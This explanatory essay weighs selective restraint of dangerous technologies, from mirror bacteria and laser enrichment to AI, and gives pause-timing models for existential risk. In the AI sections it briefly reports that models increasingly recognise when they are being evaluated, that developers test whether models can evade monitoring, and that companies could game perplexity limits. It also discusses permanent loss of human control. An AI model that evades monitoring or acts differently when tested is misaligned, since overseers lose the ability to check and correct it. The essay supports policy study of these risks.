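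Laser isotope separation, the enrichment method that Bostrom would discourage, is easy to identify, and specialists have understood its danger for decades. But the same plant can serve civilian and military uses. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and bomb material contains around 90 percent, and a plant that makes the fuel can be modified to make bomb material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial laser enrichment plant in 2012, even though the danger was known. Laser enrichment is still a fairly easy case for restraint in principle, because centrifuges already produce reactor fuel.

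DNA synthesis machines are a harder case, because laboratories use made-to-order DNA for vaccines, diagnostic tests and much of ordinary biology. The danger comes from a small number of sequences and a small number of customers. Bostrom therefore suggests restricting only unsupervised access to the technology. A few closely monitored providers could sell synthesis as a service, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine. He also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories and licenses for amateur biologists. The opportunity to impose such restrictions is shrinking, though, since companies already sell benchtop machines, and every laboratory that buys one has a reason to oppose limits on sales.

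### Mirror life

Mirror-image bacteria are the clearest recent case of a danger that scientists singled out before anyone could create it. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, but living things use only one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

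Chemists have made individual mirror-image molecules for years. The body's enzymes break them down slowly, which makes them attractive as long-lasting drugs. Some biologists hoped to build a whole mirror cell, partly to learn how life works. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of them, but she gave up the goal after concluding that it was too dangerous.

In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They had started out skeptical that mirror bacteria would be a serious threat. They argued that many immune defenses in people, other animals and plants recognize molecules by shape, and would probably work badly or not at all against the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria. Outside the body, the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check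 would have similar trouble. If mirror bacteria could also find enough to eat, which the scientists thought likely for at least some kinds, the bacteria might spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species at once.

The authors did not think containment would solve the problem, because laboratories make mistakes and somebody might remove a built-in safeguard on purpose. They believed a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

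"Confronting risks of mirror life," a 2024 paper in *Science*, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Until then, with no set end date, it called for research with that aim to be forbidden and for funders to refuse to pay for it. It did not call for a halt to making mirror-image drugs or trying to build cells from ordinary molecules, although success with ordinary cells would provide part of the method for making mirror ones. It suggested, however, that governments consider rules for some of the enabling steps.

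In 2025 researchers met to discuss the proposal at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and at the University of Manchester, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. It was harder to decide which steps toward a mirror organism should also be restricted. The main example was the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It could produce mirror-image drugs much more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also be one of the most important components of a mirror bacterium. Unlike a ban on the organism, which would deprive medicine of almost nothing, a ban on the ribosome would sacrifice some medical benefit, and researchers disagreed about whether the added safety was worth it.

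The Collingridge dilemma is unusually mild for mirror bacteria. The expected harm follows from a general property of their molecules, and scientists can check parts of the argument, such as how immune cells react to mirror proteins, without making anything that reproduces. No company sells mirror bacteria and no patients depend on them. The argument's main weakness is that nobody can safely test all of it. If it is mistaken, restraint will have delayed a scientific curiosity, which is a small loss.

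### Drawing a line in AI

AI has almost none of these advantages. The same model can write a school's website, prove a theorem, break into a computer and help design its successor. The companies that would have to stop are among the largest in the world, and more than a billion people use their products. Anyone who wants to hold back only the dangerous part of AI has to say where it begins. Proposals have used three kinds of measure: how much computing a model needed, how capable it is, and how much it contributes to AI research.

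Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the simplest measure for singling out potentially dangerous AI models. A developer knows it roughly before training starts. Lawmakers and companies have often used 10^26 operations as the threshold for the most advanced models. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below this threshold, including some that had advanced the state of the art. As IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on this threshold alone had left a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 operations since June.

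The disclosure matters for any agreement that relies on monitoring large computer clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that computers too small to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models, or might already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" allows for the strongest models to have used more compute. Both could be right. A compute threshold catches the largest current training runs, but better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so the threshold has to keep falling.

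### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a measure of how well a model has learned. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If a model assigns probabilities *p_1*, *p_2*, …, *p_N* to the tokens that actually come next in a test passage, its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is −(ln *p_1* + ln *p_2* + … + ln *p_N*)/*N*. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, and lower values are better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

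On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so tracking prediction is the key to tracking AI. He published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors would learn from them where the company stood. He then proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning.

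Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, gave the idea a broader purpose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the measure and said that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary under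 the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Downes's verdict is harsh for a first proposal, but a limit does need a number, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose one. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 and admitted that he did not know what they would be. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) quotes this passage and also points out that the companies' figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If a model's total uncertainty over a phrase is 1.8, spreading it over two tokens gives a loss of 0.9 per token and spreading it over three gives 0.6, although the model is no better at predicting the phrase. A rule that ignored this difference would therefore stop Anthropic first. OpenAI researchers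 replied that adjusting for it was not hard, which is true provided that everyone measures the same text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with more fundamental objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But loss describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The losses are OpenAI's, and the scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

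| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had different scores (130, 133 and 140) despite nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum.

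Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat with almost no downside. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test passage makes the perplexity infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice that trick, but could easily miss a subtler one, such as a slightly odd choice of training data.

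Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make the technology more dangerous, not just fail to slow it.

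The objection about reinforcement learning has support from outside Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure is adopted. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If the same ratio held at the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. OpenAI's history suggests that the effect could be smaller. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the perplexity of the company's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period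 of rapid progress. It started falling quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

Pachocki had acknowledged that his measure leaves out what happens after pretraining, which is one reason he also wrote of "other measurements." Larsen and his co-authors still support a perplexity limit because they think it would slow development somewhat and that companies could add to the standard once it existed. This is a reasonable defense of a slowdown but a much weaker defense of a safety threshold, since they also say that further reinforcement learning on existing models might already be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

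### Measuring what models can do

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the abilities of the finished model, test whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Capability tests come closer to measuring what people fear, but a developer can fully test a model only after building it, whereas compute can be estimated before training begins and loss can often be forecast from smaller runs. By the time a model can be fully tested, someone could steal it, or the company could already be using it internally. Pachocki expects the tests themselves to become less reliable, since models are getting better at recognizing when they are being evaluated. The Collingridge dilemma therefore recurs here within a few months, because the measures available early are poor indicators of danger.

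Automated AI research may be the most natural place to draw a line, because that is where AI could begin improving itself faster than people can follow. Kaplan says developers must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a new model before using it for AI research, if it could advance the frontier. Mowshowitz's outline of Amodei's plan in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement separately from the general pacing of AI. Such a rule would leave most of the field unrestricted, so companies could keep selling models for medicine, mathematics and office work.

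Outsiders can't see this activity, and insiders have trouble measuring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to put it together. The activity is also hard to define, because a model that fixes bugs in a bank's software can fix bugs in training software. The rule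 would therefore have to restrict a use of the model, not the model itself.

Some people respond by proposing much broader restrictions. In a comment under his post, Manheim argued for starting with a full stop to all training until developers had agreed on rules. That would be simple to define but would also hold back a lot of harmless work.

### What makes a category separable

Mirror bacteria are easy to single out chiefly because they are a distinct end product. A cell either has reversed molecules or it doesn't, and a laboratory wouldn't make a mirror bacterium by accident while gradually improving an ordinary one. AI ability and uranium enrichment both increase by degrees. Regulators can still set a threshold on a continuous scale, as they do for uranium, but the threshold is much more useful if the scale measures the dangerous property itself. Uranium-235 concentration does, while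 training compute and perplexity only tend to correlate with dangerous AI abilities.

The dangerous technology should also share few inputs with useful ones. Of the criteria, mirror bacteria meet this one least well, because the ribosome and the methods for building ordinary synthetic cells have legitimate uses. Researchers therefore agree more readily about the organism than about the steps leading to it. In AI, nearly everything is shared, including chips, data, algorithms and staff, so a rule confined to one dangerous use would leave companies free to keep improving most of what that use requires.

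Singling out a dangerous technology is also harder when a permitted civilian product could substitute for the forbidden one. No ordinary bacterium could replace a mirror bacterium, but a commercial enrichment plant could replace a military one, and a general-purpose model sold to programmers could be used for much of the same work as one built for AI research. Where such substitutes are common, regulators have to supervise the civilian product as well as restrict the dangerous one, as in Bostrom's plan for DNA synthesis. That plan also suggests that separability depends partly on how a technology is supplied. If researchers buy their DNA from a few monitored suppliers, each order can be checked, but this is no longer possible once every laboratory has its own synthesis machine.

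## When does waiting lower the total risk?

Holding back a dangerous technology lowers the total risk only if protective work reduces the step risk by more than the state risk that builds up during the wait. Leaving aside the lives and income lost to delay, the best waiting time depends on how fast that work goes and how dangerous the world is in the meantime.

### The timing condition

Damon Binder turned this trade-off into a simple formula in 2021, with superintelligent AI as the example. Bostrom calls Binder's model "minimalist," and it needs only three quantities:

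- *b*, the background hazard, is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe from other causes.
- *r*, the step risk, is the chance that the technology causes such a catastrophe when it arrives.
- *a* is the proportional rate at which safety work reduces *r*. If *r* is 20 percent and *a* is 10 percent a year, *r* will be about 18 percent a year later.

The model assumes that a technology that arrives safely also ends the background danger, as a superintelligent AI might do by preventing wars and pandemics. Humanity's chance of coming through is then the chance of surviving *t* years of waiting, multiplied by the chance of surviving the step:

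*e*^(−*bt*) × (1 − *r*)

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at a rate of *b*. It also reduces *r*, which makes the second factor grow at a rate of *ar*/(1 − *r*). Waiting helps as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so the best time to stop is when the two are equal:

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *b*/*a*

Waiting lowers the total risk as long as the odds of a catastrophe at the step are higher than the ratio of the background hazard to the rate of safety progress.

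As an illustration, suppose that the step risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, while the background hazard is 0.2 percent a year. The ratio *b*/*a* is 0.02, so the best policy is to wait until the step risk is just under 2 percent, which takes about 23 years. By then humanity has a 95 percent chance of having survived the wait and a 98 percent chance of surviving the step. The overall chance is about 94 percent, compared with 80 percent if nobody waits. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

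| Background hazard per year | Safety progress per year | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 10 percent | 23 years | 94 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 8 years | 84 percent |
| 2.5 percent | 10 percent | none | 80 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 50 percent | 8 years | 98 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 2 percent | 39 years | 84 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 0.5 percent | none | 80 percent |

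A short wait is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. When progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. When it is slower than 0.8 percent a year in this example, the background danger builds up faster than the protection, so waiting raises the total risk from the first day.

For someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain, a long wait makes sense even if safety progress is slow. If the step risk starts at 95 percent, progress of 0.5 percent a year justifies waiting about 240 years, which raises the chance of survival from 5 to 44 percent. This helps explain why the people most pessimistic about AI tend to ask for very long bans, even though they expect safety research to be slow.

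If the background hazard never falls below 0.2 percent a year, humanity has at most a 14 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Waiting forever would then be riskier than using even a very dangerous technology, provided that the technology would end the hazard.

That proviso matters a great deal outside AI. A world that had safely created a mirror bacterium would still face the same background hazards, such as nuclear war, so waiting to create one adds nothing to them, and any fall in the step risk is worth having. More generally, *b* should include only the dangers that the technology would remove. Other things being equal, the case for delay is therefore stronger for technologies that offer little protection from other dangers than for AI, which might offer a lot.

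### The technologies left running

The background hazard can also rise during the wait, because some of the technologies that selective restraint does not restrain may be dangerous too. If they raise the background hazard in the first example from 0.2 to 1 percent a year, the best wait falls from 23 years to about 8, and the chance of survival falls from 94 to 84 percent. If people still waited 23 years, their chance of survival would be 78 percent, slightly lower than if they had not waited.

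This is the distinctive weakness of selective restraint. A general slowdown would delay the other dangers as well, though at a far higher price.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI built that year would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. Toby Ord puts existing dangers much lower in *The Precipice* (2020), with nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each per century and all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000. From figures like these, McAleese gets a total state risk of 0.003 percent a year, about 1/300 of the reduction from a year of research. If there were no other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without adding much risk.

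The risks from other new technologies can be a reason not to delay AI. Ord estimated the risk from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30. McAleese adds Ord's figures for two broader groups of man-made risks to this and gets a total of about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. This gives new support to Bostrom's early argument for building AI first, so that it can help people through the development of other dangerous technologies. But rushing AI would also leave less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit.

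On McAleese's own figures, delaying AI for some decades would still lower the total risk, while a delay of centuries probably would not. Spread evenly over a century, the 8 percent background hazard comes to about 0.08 percent a year, less than a tenth of the reduction in risk from a year of safety research. Other technologies would have to be more than ten times as dangerous as Ord thought for the background hazard to reach 1 percent a year.

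All of these numbers are guesses made several years ago. AI itself could increase the background hazard. Bostrom worries that systems a little short of human-level generality might spread the ability to make bioweapons, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. A pause that began at that point would leave those systems in use and hold back the stronger ones that might defend against them.

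One remedy is to restrain several dangerous technologies at once, and McAleese recommends slowing advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology along with AI. But each addition makes the policy less selective and needs its own justification. A better reason for optimism is that the unrestrained technologies also include vaccines, disease sensors and secure software. If these improve quickly, the background hazard may fall during the wait, which would justify a longer wait.

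The hazard also looks different to different people. Suppose safety work cut the step risk by 10 percent a year. A government that puts its own country's chance of destruction in war at 1 percent a year, and thinks that AI would prevent it, would accept a step risk of 9 percent. For humanity as a whole, with a background hazard of 0.2 percent a year, it would be better to wait until the step risk fell to 2 percent.

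### Where safety progress comes from

Binder's formula takes the rate of safety progress as given. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) makes it depend on how an AI developer divides a growing supply of computing power among its customers, capability research (which produces stronger models) and safety research. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can do all of the developer's software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts at virtually every mental task. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

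At any moment, the hazard per month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × *e*^(−*S*)

*F* is the capability of the developer's best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *v* is the speed at which it rises. The first term, *h*(*F*), is the state hazard of having a model of that capability in use. The second term contains *k*(*F*), the step hazard of each unit of capability gained. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both kinds of hazard. Because knowledge accumulates, a discovery made now still protects people when the developer builds stronger models later.

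A pause reduces *v* to zero, which removes the step hazard but leaves the state hazard of the existing model. The danger of waiting here comes from the version of the technology that people already have, whereas in Binder's formula it came from everything except the restrained technology.

The value of one more month of pause is *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in that month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of pausing for the month. At the start of Gan's main scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

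A pause helps less the later it starts. With safety research at its usual level, a pause that starts after month 15.9 of an 18-month run does more harm than good. By then the model in use is itself dangerous, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

This assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that lessons from weak models apply fully to strong ones. But until the real system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. On that view, a pause does the most good near the end of development.

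Gan modeled a version of this idea in which research becomes three times as productive during the run and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Starting then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. In this model, pausing too early is therefore only slightly worse than pausing at the best time, but pausing too late can be worse than not pausing.

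### The scenario and its inputs

In the main scenario, full-speed development ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. Gan compares this with a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months. It then builds the same series of models it would have built at full speed, each exactly a year later.

Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so it quadruples during the learning year. Repeating the original research then takes 12.5 percent of the developer's computing power instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety, and customers receive nothing for 30 months.

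How well this works depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan therefore asks what a regulator could promise under pessimistic assumptions, and defines the "productivity bound" as the lowest productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. Learn-then-replay keeps the hazard below the scenario's limit, about 5 percent a month shared among three companies, as long as research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. If productivity is exactly at that 69 percent bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. If it is as high as the scenario assumes, the chance is 2 percent. The policy forgoes 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

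If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet the hazard limit with a delay of 12 months or less. Even using every chip for this research would not produce enough safety knowledge for the final model in that time.

These figures rest on assumed judgments, not measurements. Gan took the judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the risk at full speed at 75 percent and thought a strict safety regime could lower it to about 40 percent. Gan interpreted that regime as a 12-month pause, then set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would lower the risk to 40 percent. The model therefore can't serve as evidence that a year's pause works, because that was one of its inputs. Many people would also dispute the 75 percent; the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent.

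Some of the results are less sensitive to these choices. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the hazard limit in proportion, and the productivity bounds stayed the same. The loss of services over five years is more sensitive. It rises from 13 to 43 percent if development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, because customers then go without the services for four years.

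### If safety research achieves nothing

If the research produces no knowledge, each gain in capability carries the same step hazard however long it takes, so a slowdown leaves the total step hazard unchanged. But it adds state hazard, because the developer spends longer with each model. In Gan's scenario, a permanent limit on capability research that stretches the 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes the developer do its research with a 21-month-old model raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

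A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it, because computing power keeps growing. When development resumes, the developer has more computing power and gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The wait adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, and the faster passage afterwards removes 0.201. If computing power stood still, the pause would only add danger. Waiting adds more risk as the model in use becomes more dangerous, and a pause in which nobody learns anything raises the total risk if it starts after month 12.8.

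### What builds up during a pause

The extra computing power is an example of overhang, unused capacity that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. In AI, overhang consists mainly of chips, data centers and better algorithms. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so with four times the computing power, development restarts twice as fast. As a result, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final model by only about five months.

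People who worry about overhang usually expect the fast restart to be dangerous, yet in Gan's calculation it makes the useless pause safer. The difference lies in an assumption about step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, express it with an exponent, *ζ* (zeta). They let the hazard per month rise with the speed of progress raised to the power *ζ*, which makes the hazard of each step proportional to the speed raised to the power *ζ* − 1. When development restarts at twice the old speed, there are three possibilities:

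- If *ζ* is 1, as Gan assumes, each step is as dangerous as it would have been without the pause.
- If *ζ* is 2, each step is twice as dangerous.
- If *ζ* is one half, each step is about 29 percent less dangerous.

Nobody has measured *ζ* for AI or any other technology. A value above 1 seems more likely where warning signs take a fixed time to appear. If a flaw takes three months to show up in use, a developer working at double speed will take twice as many further steps before noticing it. Bostrom adds that a jump would leave the world no chance to adapt to weaker AI systems first.

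Overhang can also bring in more developers. McAleese points out that cheap, powerful hardware would put superintelligence within reach of small laboratories that cannot afford safety teams and that inspectors may not notice. In the worst case, the pause lasts until anyone can build a dangerous system on a personal computer. Gan's model has only one developer, so it does not account for this danger.

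But developers can also use the same surplus for protection. Learn-then-replay depends on this, because computing power grows enough during the learning year that the developer can keep its original pace with an eighth of its computing power and use the rest for safety. Without that growth, the developer would still need half of its computing power for capability research. An overhang is therefore most dangerous when a pause ends all at once and competitors use all their accumulated computing power to move faster, but it is useful if some limit on speed remains after the pause.

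McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress too, so that less capacity builds up. That would make a sudden jump less likely, but it would also leave less spare capacity for safety research, and chipmakers have strong reasons to resist it.

Biology could also have an overhang. While nobody builds mirror bacteria, permitted work on ordinary synthetic cells keeps making them easier to build. This is dangerous even if the restriction stays in place, because a laboratory that broke the rules in 20 years would have much less left to do than one that broke them today.

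### Can faster growth be safer?

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner question whether people worried about existential risk should want slower technological progress. They start with a world in which the hazard depends only on the current level of technology. The total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress lowers this total by reducing the time spent at each dangerous level. In one of their simulations, humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

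Stopping would be fatal in this world, because any constant hazard eventually leads to a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the conditions of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they repeated the century often enough, they would presumably not survive.

Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people have more reason to pay for safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if civilization ends. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls this the "pivot to safety." In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rates rises at first, while societies are too poor to give up much for safety, and later falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar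 pattern that some economists see in pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period closer. In their simulation, the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, but they chose the inputs partly to make the curve easy to see, so the date is not a forecast.

In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage that qualifies this. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds to the step risk, and growth above some rate may raise the total risk. The safest rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

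The argument holds only if, among other conditions, progress speeds up evenly in protective and dangerous technologies. The 2024 paper includes a counterexample in which a dangerous technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, while protection improves on a fixed schedule and divides the hazard by (1 + *t*)^2. The cumulative hazard is 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 0.5, humanity has a 14 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Slowing the dangerous technology to *k* = 0.25 raises the chance to 26 percent, and speeding it up to *k* = 1 or more reduces it to zero. Selective restraint is meant for this situation, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more good than speeding or slowing all research.

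Another condition is that governments respond sensibly as their countries get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that countries may fail to coordinate, and that an AI's values may become fixed before anyone recognizes the danger. Even with good policy, the hazard falls fast enough only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly as people get richer. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of the paper, warns that equally reasonable assumptions can easily overturn its conclusions, but accepts that better-off people care more about preserving their future.

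The case for speed is also weaker where the danger comes from taking new steps. Without a policy response, faster progress leaves the total step risk unchanged if *ζ* is 1 and raises it if *ζ* is higher. Good policy can make faster progress safer over a wider range of *ζ*, partly because some safety measures cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether ten laboratories are working or a hundred, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model exaggerates the savings.

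Their argument is therefore a strong objection to slowing technology in general but a much weaker one to holding back a single dangerous line of work. They recommend well-targeted measures that do little to slow overall progress. A ban on mirror bacteria easily meets that standard. A long pause in AI might not, because AI increasingly drives research in other fields, including the search for vaccines and software flaws. How much protection such a pause would delay depends partly on how capable AI is when developers stop, since existing models could still be used for this work.

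## What does waiting cost, and when is it worth the price?

The calculations so far include only the chance of an existential catastrophe. Waiting also means losing whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime, and the size of that loss depends heavily on whose good counts. Bostrom has made both the best-known argument that almost any delay is worth accepting for safety and a recent argument that most delays should be short, and the two differ mainly in whose good he counts.

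### Everyone who might ever live

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent case for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilization could support ten billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second.

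But anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should still care far more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last billions of years, while the delays people can influence last years or decades. One percent of a billion-year future is 10 million years, so Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a 50-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least one part in 20 million.

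This reasoning gives full weight to people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how our actions affect people who are alive now or will exist anyway, and extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. Bostrom thought that someone with this view should emphasize speed more, since without rapid progress people now alive would die of old age before the benefits arrived. He worked out the consequences of this view 23 years later.

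### Only people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Because of these deaths, Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence compares developing it to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. The patient might die in the operation, but will die of the disease without it.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a safe superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching gives people more expected years as long as

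(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 percent.

That result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The comparison also leaves out launching later, which is what advocates of temporary restraint want.

### How long to wait

To find the best time, Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk every year while people go on dying at the present rate. Let *m_0* be that rate (2.5 percent a year, or 1 in 40), *m_1* the much lower rate after a successful launch, and *a* the rate of safety progress. The most life-years come from launching when the risk has fallen to

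(*m_0* − *m_1*)/(*m_0* + *a*)

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes two percentage points of risk. It also gives each person a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch, and so missing the long life they would have had in the 80 percent of cases where the launch would have gone well. This lowers each person's chance of a long life by two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best wait is only eight months.

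With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the risk-only calculation justified a wait of 23 years. The danger of waiting in that calculation was a 0.2 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, whereas here it is an average person's 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying from any cause.

Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best waits are:

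| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, each extra year of life is worth less than the last | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

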